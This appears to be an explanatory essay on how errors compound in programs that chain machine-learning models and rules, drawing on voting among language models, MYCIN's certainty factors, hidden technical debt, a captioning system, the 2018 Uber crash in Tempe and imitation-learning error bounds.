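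An engineer can still choose how many approvals the committee requires. Requiring unanimity, as the invoice program does with its four conditions, lets fewer bad cases through but rejects more good ones. Li and Hai chose the number based on the costs of these two errors and tested the choice on new items from the same four tasks. This cut the expected loss by 15.7 percent compared with a simple majority. About four fifths of the gain came from considering the costs, which an engineer can do without knowing the correlations, and one fifth came from also modelling the correlations.

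Voting looks less promising in a test on Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The comparison is a little unfair to voting because the best model was chosen after the results were known. Still, the test shows that agreement among models is weak evidence when they share misconceptions.

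*Hidden Clones* (2026), a paper on models that interpret images, uses a standard formula for the effective number of independent voters in a group: n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different small models making rough numerical estimates. By the formula, 30 such estimates are equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to less than 1.7.

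*Hidden Clones* proposes giving each family of related models a single vote, so that a large family can't dominate. This makes sense if related models share more errors than unrelated ones do, but neither Li and Hai nor the paper on numerical estimates found a clear difference. Models bought from different companies may therefore be less independent than a buyer would expect, and measuring the overlap in their errors directly seems safer.

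### A pipeline that finds and repairs security flaws

Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024), in *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines*, apply this arithmetic to software that repairs other software. One model looks for vulnerable code, a tool tries to repair whatever the model flags, and the same model then checks the repairs. The tool can repair only the flaws that reach it, so:

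overall fix rate = fix rate of the repair tool × recall of the detector

Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real flaws that a detector finds. Mezzi and colleagues collected 2,328 recall figures from 115 publications. The figures ranged from 0.07 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.74. A tool that repairs half of the flaws it receives from a detector could therefore repair about 3 to 50 percent of all flaws, depending on the detector, and 37 percent at the mean recall.

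Mezzi and colleagues' main example is AIBugHunter, which joins a detector and a repair tool that its developers had tested only separately. In a set of 879 code samples, all of them vulnerable, a detector with its published recall of 0.86 would flag 756. The repair tool, with a published success rate of 0.44, would fix 333 of these. The whole pipeline would therefore fix 38 percent of the flaws, a lower rate than either part's. Mezzi and colleagues count 423 uncorrected flaws, but they leave out the 123 that the detector would miss, which bring the total to 546.

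They also warn that performance could be an order of magnitude lower than it appears, 0.03 instead of 0.44. The 0.44 describes the repair tool alone, and the 0.03 is a rather extreme worst case that assumes the detector is as bad as the worst one in the literature. With a detector of average recall, the pipeline would fix about 33 percent. A detector may well do worse on unfamiliar code than in its developers' tests, but the calculation doesn't show that a fall to 0.03 is likely.

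The final check can make the pipeline seem more successful than it is. If the detector again misses 14 percent of flaws, it passes about 59 of the 423 failed repairs as sound. Assuming it accepts all the good repairs, the pipeline would then report 392 successes among 756 flagged samples, or 52 percent, when it had fixed only 38 percent of all flaws. The check also can't recover the 123 flaws the detector missed at the start, because they never reach the repair tool.

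Mezzi and colleagues got these results from formulas and simulations, not from tests of a running pipeline. They mostly make generous assumptions, such as that the repair tool never damages sound code. But they may be too pessimistic about the detector's second check, after a failed repair. If the repair barely changed the code, a detector that caught the flaw once will probably catch it again.

### Low error rates and large numbers

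A rule can also do a lot of harm without amplifying errors, because it runs so often. A clerk who handles 50 invoices a day and wrongly pays one in 10,000 makes that mistake about once in 200 working days. A payment system with the same error rate and a million payments a day makes it 100 times a day. If the weapons scanners in Baltimore's high schools had a false-alarm rate of only 1 percent, they would wrongly stop about 140 students every morning.

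With the first mix of documents, the invoice program wrongly pays 0.8 percent of what it receives. At 500 euros each, these payments cost the company about half a million euros a year. If the program received twice as many documents, the loss would double even if every accuracy figure stayed the same.

Testing often misses errors that are rare but costly in total. Suppose the company tries a new rule on 1,000 documents and finds no wrong payments. If the true error rate were 0.3 percent, a test of this size would still find no errors about 5 percent of the time. The company therefore can't confidently rule out that rate, which would mean 30 wrong payments a month. To rule out more than three a month with the same confidence, it would need to test about 10,000 documents and find no errors.

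High volume also makes it impractical for people to check every result. Mezzi and colleagues mention a study that ran an automated tool over 246,000 changes to software. If such a tool mislabelled 1 percent of them, it would make 2,460 errors. They also cite two other large automated studies of software whose results later researchers found largely incorrect, and blame the lack of manual checks and stated uncertainty.

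Some of these errors never come to light. False alarms lead to customer complaints or extra work for staff, but a missed flaw has no visible effect until somebody exploits it. In a survey quoted by Mezzi and colleagues, one user of security-testing tools said that "no one ever reports about false negatives".

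## Why parts that work alone can fail together

Two sound rules can together produce a wrong conclusion even when every input is right. The arithmetic for rule chains leaves out these errors because it assumes that every rule is sound and accounts only for how often the inputs are wrong. The errors come from rules that really mean "A suggests B". Most rules that act on a model's guess mean this, even if the programmer wrote them as "if A, then B".

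### Wet grass and the sprinkler

"If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect" is a rule of logic. Its conclusion follows regardless of what else a person knows about the lines, a property called *locality*. It also follows regardless of how the person learned that the lines are parallel, a property called *detachment*. The terms come from *The Certainty-Factor Model*, in which Heckerman credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl with the distinction.

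Uncertain rules often lack both properties. Dechter's lecture slides *Probabilistic Reasoning; Network-based reasoning* (2011) give the example that wet grass suggests rain. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of nights, a sprinkler runs on 10 percent of nights regardless of the weather, and nothing else wets the grass. The grass is then wet on 37 percent of mornings, and it has rained on 81 percent of those. But if the owner learns that the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain drops back to 30 percent. Locality fails because the rule "wet grass suggests rain" no longer holds once the owner learns this additional fact.

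Detachment, which means using a conclusion without regard to how it was derived, fails when a program combines the rules "if the grass is wet, it probably rained" and "if the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet". Each rule is reasonable alone, but a program that chains them will treat a running sprinkler as evidence of rain.

The same thing can happen in the invoice program. Suppose a rule skips the check of bank details for any supplier on a list of trusted firms. This is sensible as long as clerks put the firms on the list. If the program later starts adding every supplier it has paid automatically, one wrong guess can put a stranger on the list, and the unchanged rule will skip the check for that stranger every month.

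Heckerman attributes the difference to what an uncertain rule leaves out. A burglary doesn't always set off an alarm, because the battery may be dead or the burglar may have cut a wire. A single number for "burglary causes alarm" summarises all such exceptions but omits how they interact with other facts.

*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013; first published in 1988) examines a common argument for expert systems, that people can add or delete rules without modifying the others. The paper separates two properties that this argument confuses. *Syntactic modularity* means that the program still runs after someone adds or deletes a rule, and *semantic modularity* means that the remaining rules are still valid. Uncertain rules have syntactic modularity by design but rarely have semantic modularity. The two are easy to confuse because a program with an invalid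 rule doesn't stop with an error message.

### MYCIN and its certainty factors

Heckerman and Horvitz's main example is MYCIN, an expert system that researchers at Stanford developed in the early 1970s. It used about 600 rules to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. Each rule had a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 to 1 showing how much the evidence should change a physician's belief in the conclusion. One rule assigned a factor of 0.4 to the conclusion that an organism was Pseudomonas if it was gram-negative, rod-shaped, and found in a blood culture from a patient with serious burns.

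When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combines them in parallel:

combined factor = x + y − xy

In MYCIN, two rules that support the same conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.6 each give a combined factor of 0.84. When the conclusion of one rule is the condition of the next, MYCIN multiplies their factors. If a rule needs several conditions, MYCIN uses the lowest of their factors. In Heckerman's example, a grimace suggests chest pain (0.7), a hand at the throat suggests shortness of breath (0.9), and the two symptoms together suggest a heart attack (0.9). The factor for a heart attack is therefore 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63.

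The parallel formula gives the same total whatever the order of the evidence, and the total never exceeds 1, but the formula takes no account of where the evidence came from. Heckerman describes someone who gets reports from radio, television and a newspaper that the Chernobyl disaster has killed thousands of people, and then learns that all three came from the same source. If each report has a factor of 0.6, the formula gives 0.84 after two reports and 0.94 after three, but the factor should stay at 0.6 if the later reports only repeat the first.

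This error, called *double counting*, is just as easy to make with machine-learning outputs. A programmer might decide that an invoice is safe if one model recognises the supplier's name and another recognises its logo. But both models read the same letterhead, so a fraudster who copies it will fool both.

### The independence that the formulas need

Heckerman showed that the parallel formula follows exactly from probability theory under certain conditions. The factor must stand for a *likelihood ratio*, written λ, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. When the evidence supports the hypothesis, the conversion is:

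certainty factor = (λ − 1) / λ

So a factor of 0.6 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Two independent pieces of evidence with that ratio have a combined ratio of 2.5 × 2.5, or 6.25, which converts back to a factor of 0.84.

The independence has to hold twice, once for cases where the hypothesis H is true and once for cases where it is false. If E is the new evidence and e is any other evidence about H, then:

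p(E | H and e) = p(E | H)

p(E | not H and e) = p(E | not H)

Heckerman and Horvitz state that when several pieces of evidence bear on one hypothesis, the rules have semantic modularity if and only if both equations hold. A similar condition applies to rules combined in series. If A is evidence for B and B is evidence for C, then once someone knows whether B is true, learning A must not change the probability of C.

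These conditions are hard to meet when there are more than two possible answers. Heckerman and Horvitz imagine a person holding one of three equally likely urns. One contains a white ball and a black ball, one only white balls and one only black balls. The person draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. If the first ball is black, the probability that the urn is mixed stays at one in three, so the rule "black suggests the mixed urn" should have a factor of 0. But if a black ball follows a white one, the urn must be mixed and the same rule should have a factor of 1, so no single factor is right in both cases. The same problem arises in a program that weighs clues to decide whether a document is an invoice, a reminder or a contract.

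Another difficulty arises when one effect has several possible causes. In a story Heckerman takes up, two neighbours, Dr Watson and Mrs Gibbons, call Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Dr Watson likes practical jokes, so his call supports "alarm" with a factor of only 0.5, while Mrs Gibbons's call supports it with a factor of 0.9. Together the calls give "alarm" a factor of 0.95. The alarm supports "burglary" with a factor of 0.99, so the calls support "burglary" with a factor of 0.94.

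Holmes then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. Under the rules, the newscast supports "earthquake" (0.9998) and an earthquake supports "alarm" (0.95). The program therefore raises the factor for the alarm, which raises the factor for a burglary from 0.94 to 0.99. The factor for a burglary should fall, because the earthquake explains the ringing. With the probabilities Heckerman gives for this story, it should be about 0.83.

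The same probabilities show how misleading it can be to read a certainty factor as a probability. Before the calls, the probability of a burglary is 0.01 percent. The calls are strong evidence, with a certainty factor of 0.94, but the base rate is so low that they raise the probability to only about 0.16 percent. The newscast then lowers it to about 0.06 percent.

A programmer could try adding the rule "if there was an earthquake, a burglary is less likely". But if nobody had called, news of an earthquake shouldn't change Holmes's belief in a burglary. The programmer would need separate rules for an earthquake with and without a call. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, point out that if Holmes had to infer the earthquake from many small clues, the number of rules would grow exponentially with the number of clues. Ten yes-or-no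 clues have 1,024 combinations. They propose using a Bayesian network instead, which records the direct dependencies between facts and calculates the rest.

Even the meaning of the factors was unclear. MYCIN's creators originally defined a positive factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, or (p(H | E) − p(H)) / (1 − p(H)). *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz and Heckerman, 2014), another paper from the 1980s, shows that this definition conflicts with how MYCIN used the factors. Under the definition, equally strong pieces of evidence can have different factors. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 raises a probability of 1 percent to 50 percent, which is a factor of 0.49. A second, independent piece of evidence with the same ratio raises 50 percent to 99 percent, which is a factor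 of 0.98. The experts who supplied the numbers also tended to state how probable a conclusion was given the evidence, when the program needed a measure of how much the evidence changed that probability. Horvitz and Heckerman found the same confusion in INTERNIST-1, an expert system for internal medicine.

### Why MYCIN gave good advice anyway

MYCIN did well in an evaluation despite the many faults in its treatment of uncertainty. Eight infectious-disease specialists judged prescriptions for ten patients with meningitis without knowing which came from the program. MYCIN received an acceptability rating of 65 percent, while five members of the medical faculty received between 42.5 and 62.5 percent. Its lead over the best of the five amounts to two of the 80 judgements, so it is safer to say that MYCIN matched the faculty than that it beat them.

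In tests, small changes in the certainty factors also had relatively little effect on MYCIN's results. UT Austin's *Sensitivity Analysis*, a page of teaching material, attributes this partly to MYCIN's caution in treating for every organism with a factor above 0.2. Double counting could raise an organism's factor from 0.6 to 0.84, but MYCIN would treat for it either way. A low threshold makes sense when missing an organism can kill the patient and an unnecessary antibiotic usually does much less harm.

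This is good evidence that a program can make the right decisions with wrong probabilities, but it doesn't show that the formulas are reliable in general. If a program acts only above 0.8, the difference between 0.6 and 0.84 changes its decision. Changing each factor slightly is also a poor test for a missing dependency, such as the one between earthquakes and burglaries, where the factor has to change a great deal. MYCIN never went into routine use, so nobody found out how it would have handled the unusual cases of a working hospital.

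### Changing anything changes everything

In modern programs, training sets most of the numbers that experts once supplied, but the parts still depend on each other in ways that are hard to see. In the 2015 Google paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues call one form of this *entanglement*. A model mixes all its inputs, so if one input changes, the weight of every other input may change too. The same is true of adding an input, removing one or adjusting a training setting. They call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

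When models are entangled, improving one can make the whole system worse. The majority vote of three independent models cut the error rate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. Suppose an engineer replaces one of them with a model that is wrong only 5 percent of the time, but all its errors fall on documents that one of the other models also gets wrong. The majority is now wrong 5.5 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as before.

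Sculley and colleagues also warn about *correction cascades*. An engineer who needs a slightly different model may train a second one to correct the first one's output. Others then build further corrections on top. Eventually, improving any one of the models makes the whole system worse, because the later models rely on the errors of the earlier ones.

Hand-written rules can create the same dependency. Suppose the model that reads amounts ignores the decimal comma on one supplier's invoices, so that 94,00 euros becomes 9,400. A programmer corrects this with a rule that divides the supplier's amounts by 100. A year later, the company installs a better model that reads the comma correctly. When the supplier sends an invoice for 9,400 euros, the rule turns the amount into 94, and the invoice passes as one below the 1,000-euro limit. Installing the better model can therefore cost the company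 thousands of euros, because the rule still corrects for the old model's error.

Sculley and colleagues use the term *undeclared consumers* for other systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the people who maintain the model. For instance, a company's finance department might find a model's supplier scores in a log file and use them to decide which firms to pay early. The team that runs the model wouldn't know to warn the finance department before an update. Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access to the output, because engineers under deadline pressure will otherwise use whatever signal is convenient.

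Correcting a known fault can also do damage. If a model's scores are too high, a second model trained on them will probably have learned to compensate. If someone later corrects the scores quietly, the second model will keep compensating for an error that no longer exists.

### A better model that doubles the queue

Sculley and colleagues note that thresholds are also often set by hand, and that a threshold may become invalid when the model learns from new data.

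Suppose the invoice company uses a model to identify the type of each document it receives. If the model's confidence score is above 0.9, the program files the document automatically. Otherwise, a clerk files it. The company receives 10,000 documents a month. The old model identifies 90 percent of them correctly. The new model identifies 95 percent correctly but gives lower confidence scores.

| Model and threshold | Filed automatically | Wrong among these | Sent to clerks |
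|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 0.9 | 7,000 | 420 (6%) | 3,000 |
| New model, 0.9 | 4,000 | 40 (1%) | 6,000 |
| New model, 0.75 | 7,500 | 200 (2.7%) | 2,500 |

On the day of the update, the clerks' queue doubles. A clerk handles 50 documents a day, so the extra 3,000 a month take 60 working days, which means hiring about three more people. The new model is better in every respect that the company cares about, but the clerks will conclude that it is worse. With a threshold of 0.75, it would file more documents than the old model and make fewer than half as many errors, but somebody has to find that threshold by checking the new model's scores against documents whose type is already known.

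The opposite case is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to complain. If the new model gave higher scores, 9,000 documents might pass the threshold. The queue would shrink to 1,000, which would probably please the managers. But 450 of the documents that passed might be wrong, more than the old model's 420, even though the new model makes half as many errors overall.

Sculley and colleagues suggest several precautions. A program can recalculate its thresholds for each model, using data the model was not trained on. A company can also keep a frozen version of the old model until it has checked the new one, though the frozen version gradually goes out of date. They recommend comparing each label's share of the predictions with its share of the true answers. This comparison is a useful alarm, but it would miss the doubled queue if only the scores had changed. A limit on how many actions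 a program may take would work better for the bold model. With a limit of 8,000 automatic filings a month, the program would stop and alert someone before it reached 9,000.

If the guess comes from a language model, a change in the wording of the reply can break a rule. Suppose a rule files a document as an invoice only when the reply is exactly "yes". If a new version of the model returns "Yes." with a capital letter and a full stop, every invoice goes to a clerk. The model is as accurate as before, so a test of accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. A company that rents the model from a provider may not get to choose when the update happens.

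### Repairing a captioning system by hand

These cases are invented or come from engineers' general experience. For a measured example, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, tested how repairs to single parts affected a system that writes captions for photographs. The system has three parts:

- A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the photograph, each with a score. It knows 1,000 words.
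- A language model turns these words into 500 likely sentences, without access to the photograph.
- A reranker compares the sentences with the photograph and picks the best match.

Building a better version of each part to see whether it helps would be expensive, so Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to simulate the improvements. The workers corrected a part's output by hand, for example by deleting objects that were not in the photograph. The rest of the system then ran on the corrected output, and workers rated the new captions from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it a 4 or 5. Testing all the repairs together on 1,000 photographs cost $1,850.

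| What the workers repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector: activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector: objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector: objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

Most repairs helped, some of them a great deal, but the benefit was hard to predict. The system's designers had assumed that the detector was the best place to start, but the reranker was better. Repairing the language model alone gained only 1.5 percentage points, because most captions with bad language had other faults too.

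Correcting the activities in the detector's list did not help. Given the right verbs, the language model sometimes generated nonsense such as "A woman holding an office". The drop from 57.8 to 57.1 percent is only seven photographs in 1,000 and could be chance, although an automatic comparison with human-written captions also showed a small decline.

Individual photographs show more clearly that a repair can do harm. In one, a teddy bear wearing glasses sits on a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed a computer, and the system's caption described a teddy bear on top of a computer, which is nearly right. After workers removed the computer from the list, the caption became a person with glasses holding a teddy bear. The language model added the person because teddy bears with glasses are rare in the captions it learned from.

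It can also be impossible to say which part is at fault. For another photograph, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender, and any of three parts could have prevented the error. The detector listed a blender with a low score of 0.57, the language model built an odd sentence around it, and the reranker picked that sentence despite the score.

The reranker is limited by the sentences it receives. Workers found a suitable caption among its top ten for 80.8 percent of the photographs. Repairing all three parts produced satisfactory captions for 86.9 percent, which exceeds that limit because the earlier repairs gave the reranker better sentences to choose from. These figures are closer to an upper bound than to a forecast, because engineers are unlikely to build a detector as good as people correcting its list by hand.

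### Parts without a specification

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) uses the captioning system to argue that programs with several models are hard to repair because the models have no *specification*, meaning a statement of which output is correct for each input.

They compare it with a program that calculates taxes in three steps: income, deductions and the text of the tax return. If the deductions are wrong, an engineer can check whether the income was right. If it was, the fault lies in the step that calculates deductions. Repairing that step may expose an existing error elsewhere that the fault had hidden, but the engineer can find that error in the same way.

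No such check exists for a caption, because people disagree about what makes a good one. Even when the right answer is clear, as with "is this an invoice?", engineers expect a model to be wrong sometimes, so they can't call each wrong guess a bug. They can measure each model's average accuracy, but they can't deduce from those averages how the whole program will behave.

Kästner and colleagues don't think this problem is entirely new. Ordinary programs often have vague specifications too, and parts that work correctly alone can interfere with each other. In one of their examples, a blog has two add-ons. One replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and the other replaces ":]" with a smiling face. If the smiling-face add-on runs first, it replaces the end of the weather tag, and readers see "[:weather" followed by a smiling face.

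Engineers handle such conflicts partly by deciding in advance how to settle them. If several parts of a self-driving car request different speeds, the car can always take the lowest. This works well for most conflicts about speed, but stopping on a motorway because one model mistook a shadow for an obstacle is also unsafe. The invoice program similarly sends a document to a clerk if any of its four models outputs "no". This protects the company when the models disagree, but not when all four wrongly output "yes".

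Kästner and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system as well as its parts. Developers can give each part a set of clear cases that the complete program must always get right, such as photographs of obvious traffic lights for a car. The invoice company could keep a few hundred old invoices with known correct decisions and run them through all the models and rules after every update. If these included a large invoice from the supplier that uses decimal commas, the test would show that the program now divides a correct amount by 100.

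The number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the size of the system. Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, contained 18 models in the version that Kästner and colleagues describe. That makes 153 pairs of models that could conflict, not counting the rules between them.

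## When one wrong guess spoils the next: the Tempe crash of 2018

In the invoice program, a wrong guess about one document usually doesn't affect guesses about the next. A self-driving car estimates many times a second what each object around it is and where that object is going, and each estimate can depend on earlier ones. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her a pedestrian.

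The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which lists each label the software gave Herzberg and the path it predicted for her.

### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. the car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph. It had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The system reported no sensor failures. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Herzberg was crossing from the left, where there was no crosswalk.

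The software first labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. Rules then predicted the object's path from its *goal* and its *tracking history* (the positions where the sensors had already detected it). The goal depended on the label. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
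|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

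Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the paths the software had predicted for Herzberg crossed the car's, so it did not brake. It then planned to steer around her on the right. This might have worked if she had been standing still, but she was walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around her, and the software detected an emergency.

The car did not brake for the next second. It sounded an alert and began to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after. The car had lost a few miles per hour by the time of impact, mostly because it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction.

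### What the rules did with the labels

The sensors recorded Herzberg's position throughout. When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the central reservation. Judging by the lane widths, she then walked roughly 30 feet to the point of impact, at a little over 5 feet per second. A vehicle that keeps to its lane doesn't move 5 feet sideways every second, so her positions alone were strong evidence against most of the predicted paths.

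The software lost this evidence because, whenever an object's label changed, it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its new path. At 4.2 seconds, it had been detecting Herzberg for 1.4 seconds, but it treated her as a new object with no known movement. The rule might be sensible if a new label usually meant a new object. Here the label kept changing for the same object, much like a score that flickers around a threshold, so the software repeatedly ignored her earlier movement.

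A second rule had the software treat any object labelled "other" as stationary and ignore it unless it was directly in the car's path. The label meant only that the software could not identify the object, which is no evidence that the object would stay still.

When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the goal assigned to that label determined the predicted path. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the software had labeled Herzberg a "vehicle" for 0.3 seconds, during which she had walked less than 2 feet, and it predicted that she would travel along the left lane as a vehicle would. It made the same prediction after labeling her a "bicycle" for 0.1 seconds.

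The correct label might not have helped much either. The rules gave a pedestrian no goal unless there was a crosswalk nearby, although the software could still use a pedestrian's speed to predict a crossing if it kept the label. This rule had no direct effect in the crash, because the software never labelled the victim a pedestrian. (The NTSB also attributes the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk, which is a little hard to reconcile with its description of the rule.) Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, partly with motorised dummies, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

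### One second without braking

Two more rules applied once the software had recognised the danger. The first defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a *jerk* (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 metres per second cubed. The second held back braking in an emergency for one second, or until the operator took over, while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay, called *action suppression*, because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

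After that second, the car used its full permitted braking only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

These rules worked badly together because the delay worked well only for false alarms. An emergency meant a situation that the permitted braking could not resolve, and driving towards a real obstacle for another second could only make it worse. A real emergency would therefore always end in a gradual slowdown unless the obstacle moved away or the operator stepped in.

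Removing the delay alone would not have saved Herzberg. With jerk limited to 5 metres per second cubed, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its full permitted braking, and it had only 1.2. By simple arithmetic, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The brakes could slow the car much faster than the limits allowed, at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared, according to police measurements. At that rate the car could stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres, and it was about 22 metres from her when the emergency began. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at a far lower speed.

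The lost tracking history mattered more at an earlier stage. Within Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, so it could have started braking as late as about 2.3 seconds before impact and still stopped in time. By then, the sensors had been detecting Herzberg for more than three seconds.

### Volvo's simulation and Uber's repairs

The XC90 came with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

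After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did not react, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations because it slowed enough for her to walk past. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

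Volvo ran this simulation on its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real system might have done worse. Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so its advantage in the simulation seems to come largely from braking hard immediately.

Uber changed each of these rules before it resumed testing in December 2018. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and it includes crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. Uber removed the one-second delay, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, and made the car brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Engineers also moved Uber's radars to another frequency and agreed which system takes priority, so Volvo's emergency braking now stays on.

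When Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than four seconds before it, and avoided her. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the car would handle a situation Uber's engineers had not foreseen, because they already knew about the crash when they changed the software. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. However, it had lowered its maximum testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, and the result might not hold at the higher speed.

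### What the Board blamed

The NTSB named the operator's inattention, not the software, as the probable cause. She failed to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. In a reconstruction under the same lighting, a police officer driving slowly towards the site could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, a distance the car would take almost ten seconds to cover at 45 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

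The National Transportation Safety Board listed Uber's poor safety practices as contributing causes. The company had not assessed the risks adequately, rarely checked on its operators, and did too little against *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The Board also blamed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the state's committee on self-driving vehicles met only twice.

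The rules were only one of several layers that failed, and a car under development will have faults. But Uber relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, while its software withheld the alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. That left the operator too little time to act, so the software's abstaining was of little use.

### Why errors can grow with the square of the number of steps

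Each changed label in Tempe did more harm than a single wrong prediction, because it also removed information from the predictions that followed. A wrong entry on the invoice program's list of trusted firms has a similar lasting effect. Suppose the program wrongly adds 10 unfamiliar firms a month, and each then sends one fraudulent invoice every month. Because the firms stay on the list, the company makes 10 wrong payments in the first month, 20 in the second and 120 in the twelfth. The total is 780 after one year and 3,000 after two, nearly four times as many. If each error led to only one wrong payment, the totals would be 120 and 240.

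In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed how errors of this kind compound in *imitation learning*, which trains a model to copy an expert's decisions. For example, a model can learn to steer from images of a road paired with a human driver's steering. Suppose it disagrees with the driver in a share ε of the situations the driver meets, and makes T decisions in a row. If its errors didn't affect later inputs, it would make about T × ε mistakes. But a wrong turn takes the car towards the edge of the road, where a good driver rarely goes, so the model has few examples of what to do there and is more likely to make another error.

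If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total expected cost has this limit:

expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

Until its first error, the model is in the same situations the expert would be in, so the measured error rate applies. By the union bound, the chance of an error somewhere in the T steps is at most Tε. After the first error, the measurements provide no guarantee, so in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong. There are at most T of these, so the bound is T × Tε = T²ε.

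Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of error at each step until its first error, then gets every later step wrong. On average, it will get about 4.9 of 100 steps wrong, and about 18.8 of 200. If errors didn't affect later steps, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that the cost does grow with the square of T on some problems. But this is a worst case, and many systems recover from their errors. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, suggests reading T as how long one mistake can keep having effects. A car that drifts slightly and returns to the middle of its lane within two seconds has a short effective T, however long the journey.

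Ross and colleagues give a second bound that takes recovery into account:

expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + uTε

Here u is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately. The error rate ε is now measured on the situations that the model itself gets into. To derive the bound, suppose the expert makes all T decisions, then hands them to the model one at a time, starting with the first. A handover adds cost only when the model disagrees with the expert, and then at most u, so on average it adds at most u times the error rate at that step. Together, the T handovers add at most uTε.

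If a few steps are enough to recover from any error, u is a small constant and the cost grows only in proportion to T. In the invoice example, if a clerk removed each stranger from the list after three payments, the company would make 330 wrong payments in the first year and 690 over two years, about twice as many. If recovery is impossible, u can be as large as T, and the cost can again grow with the square of T.

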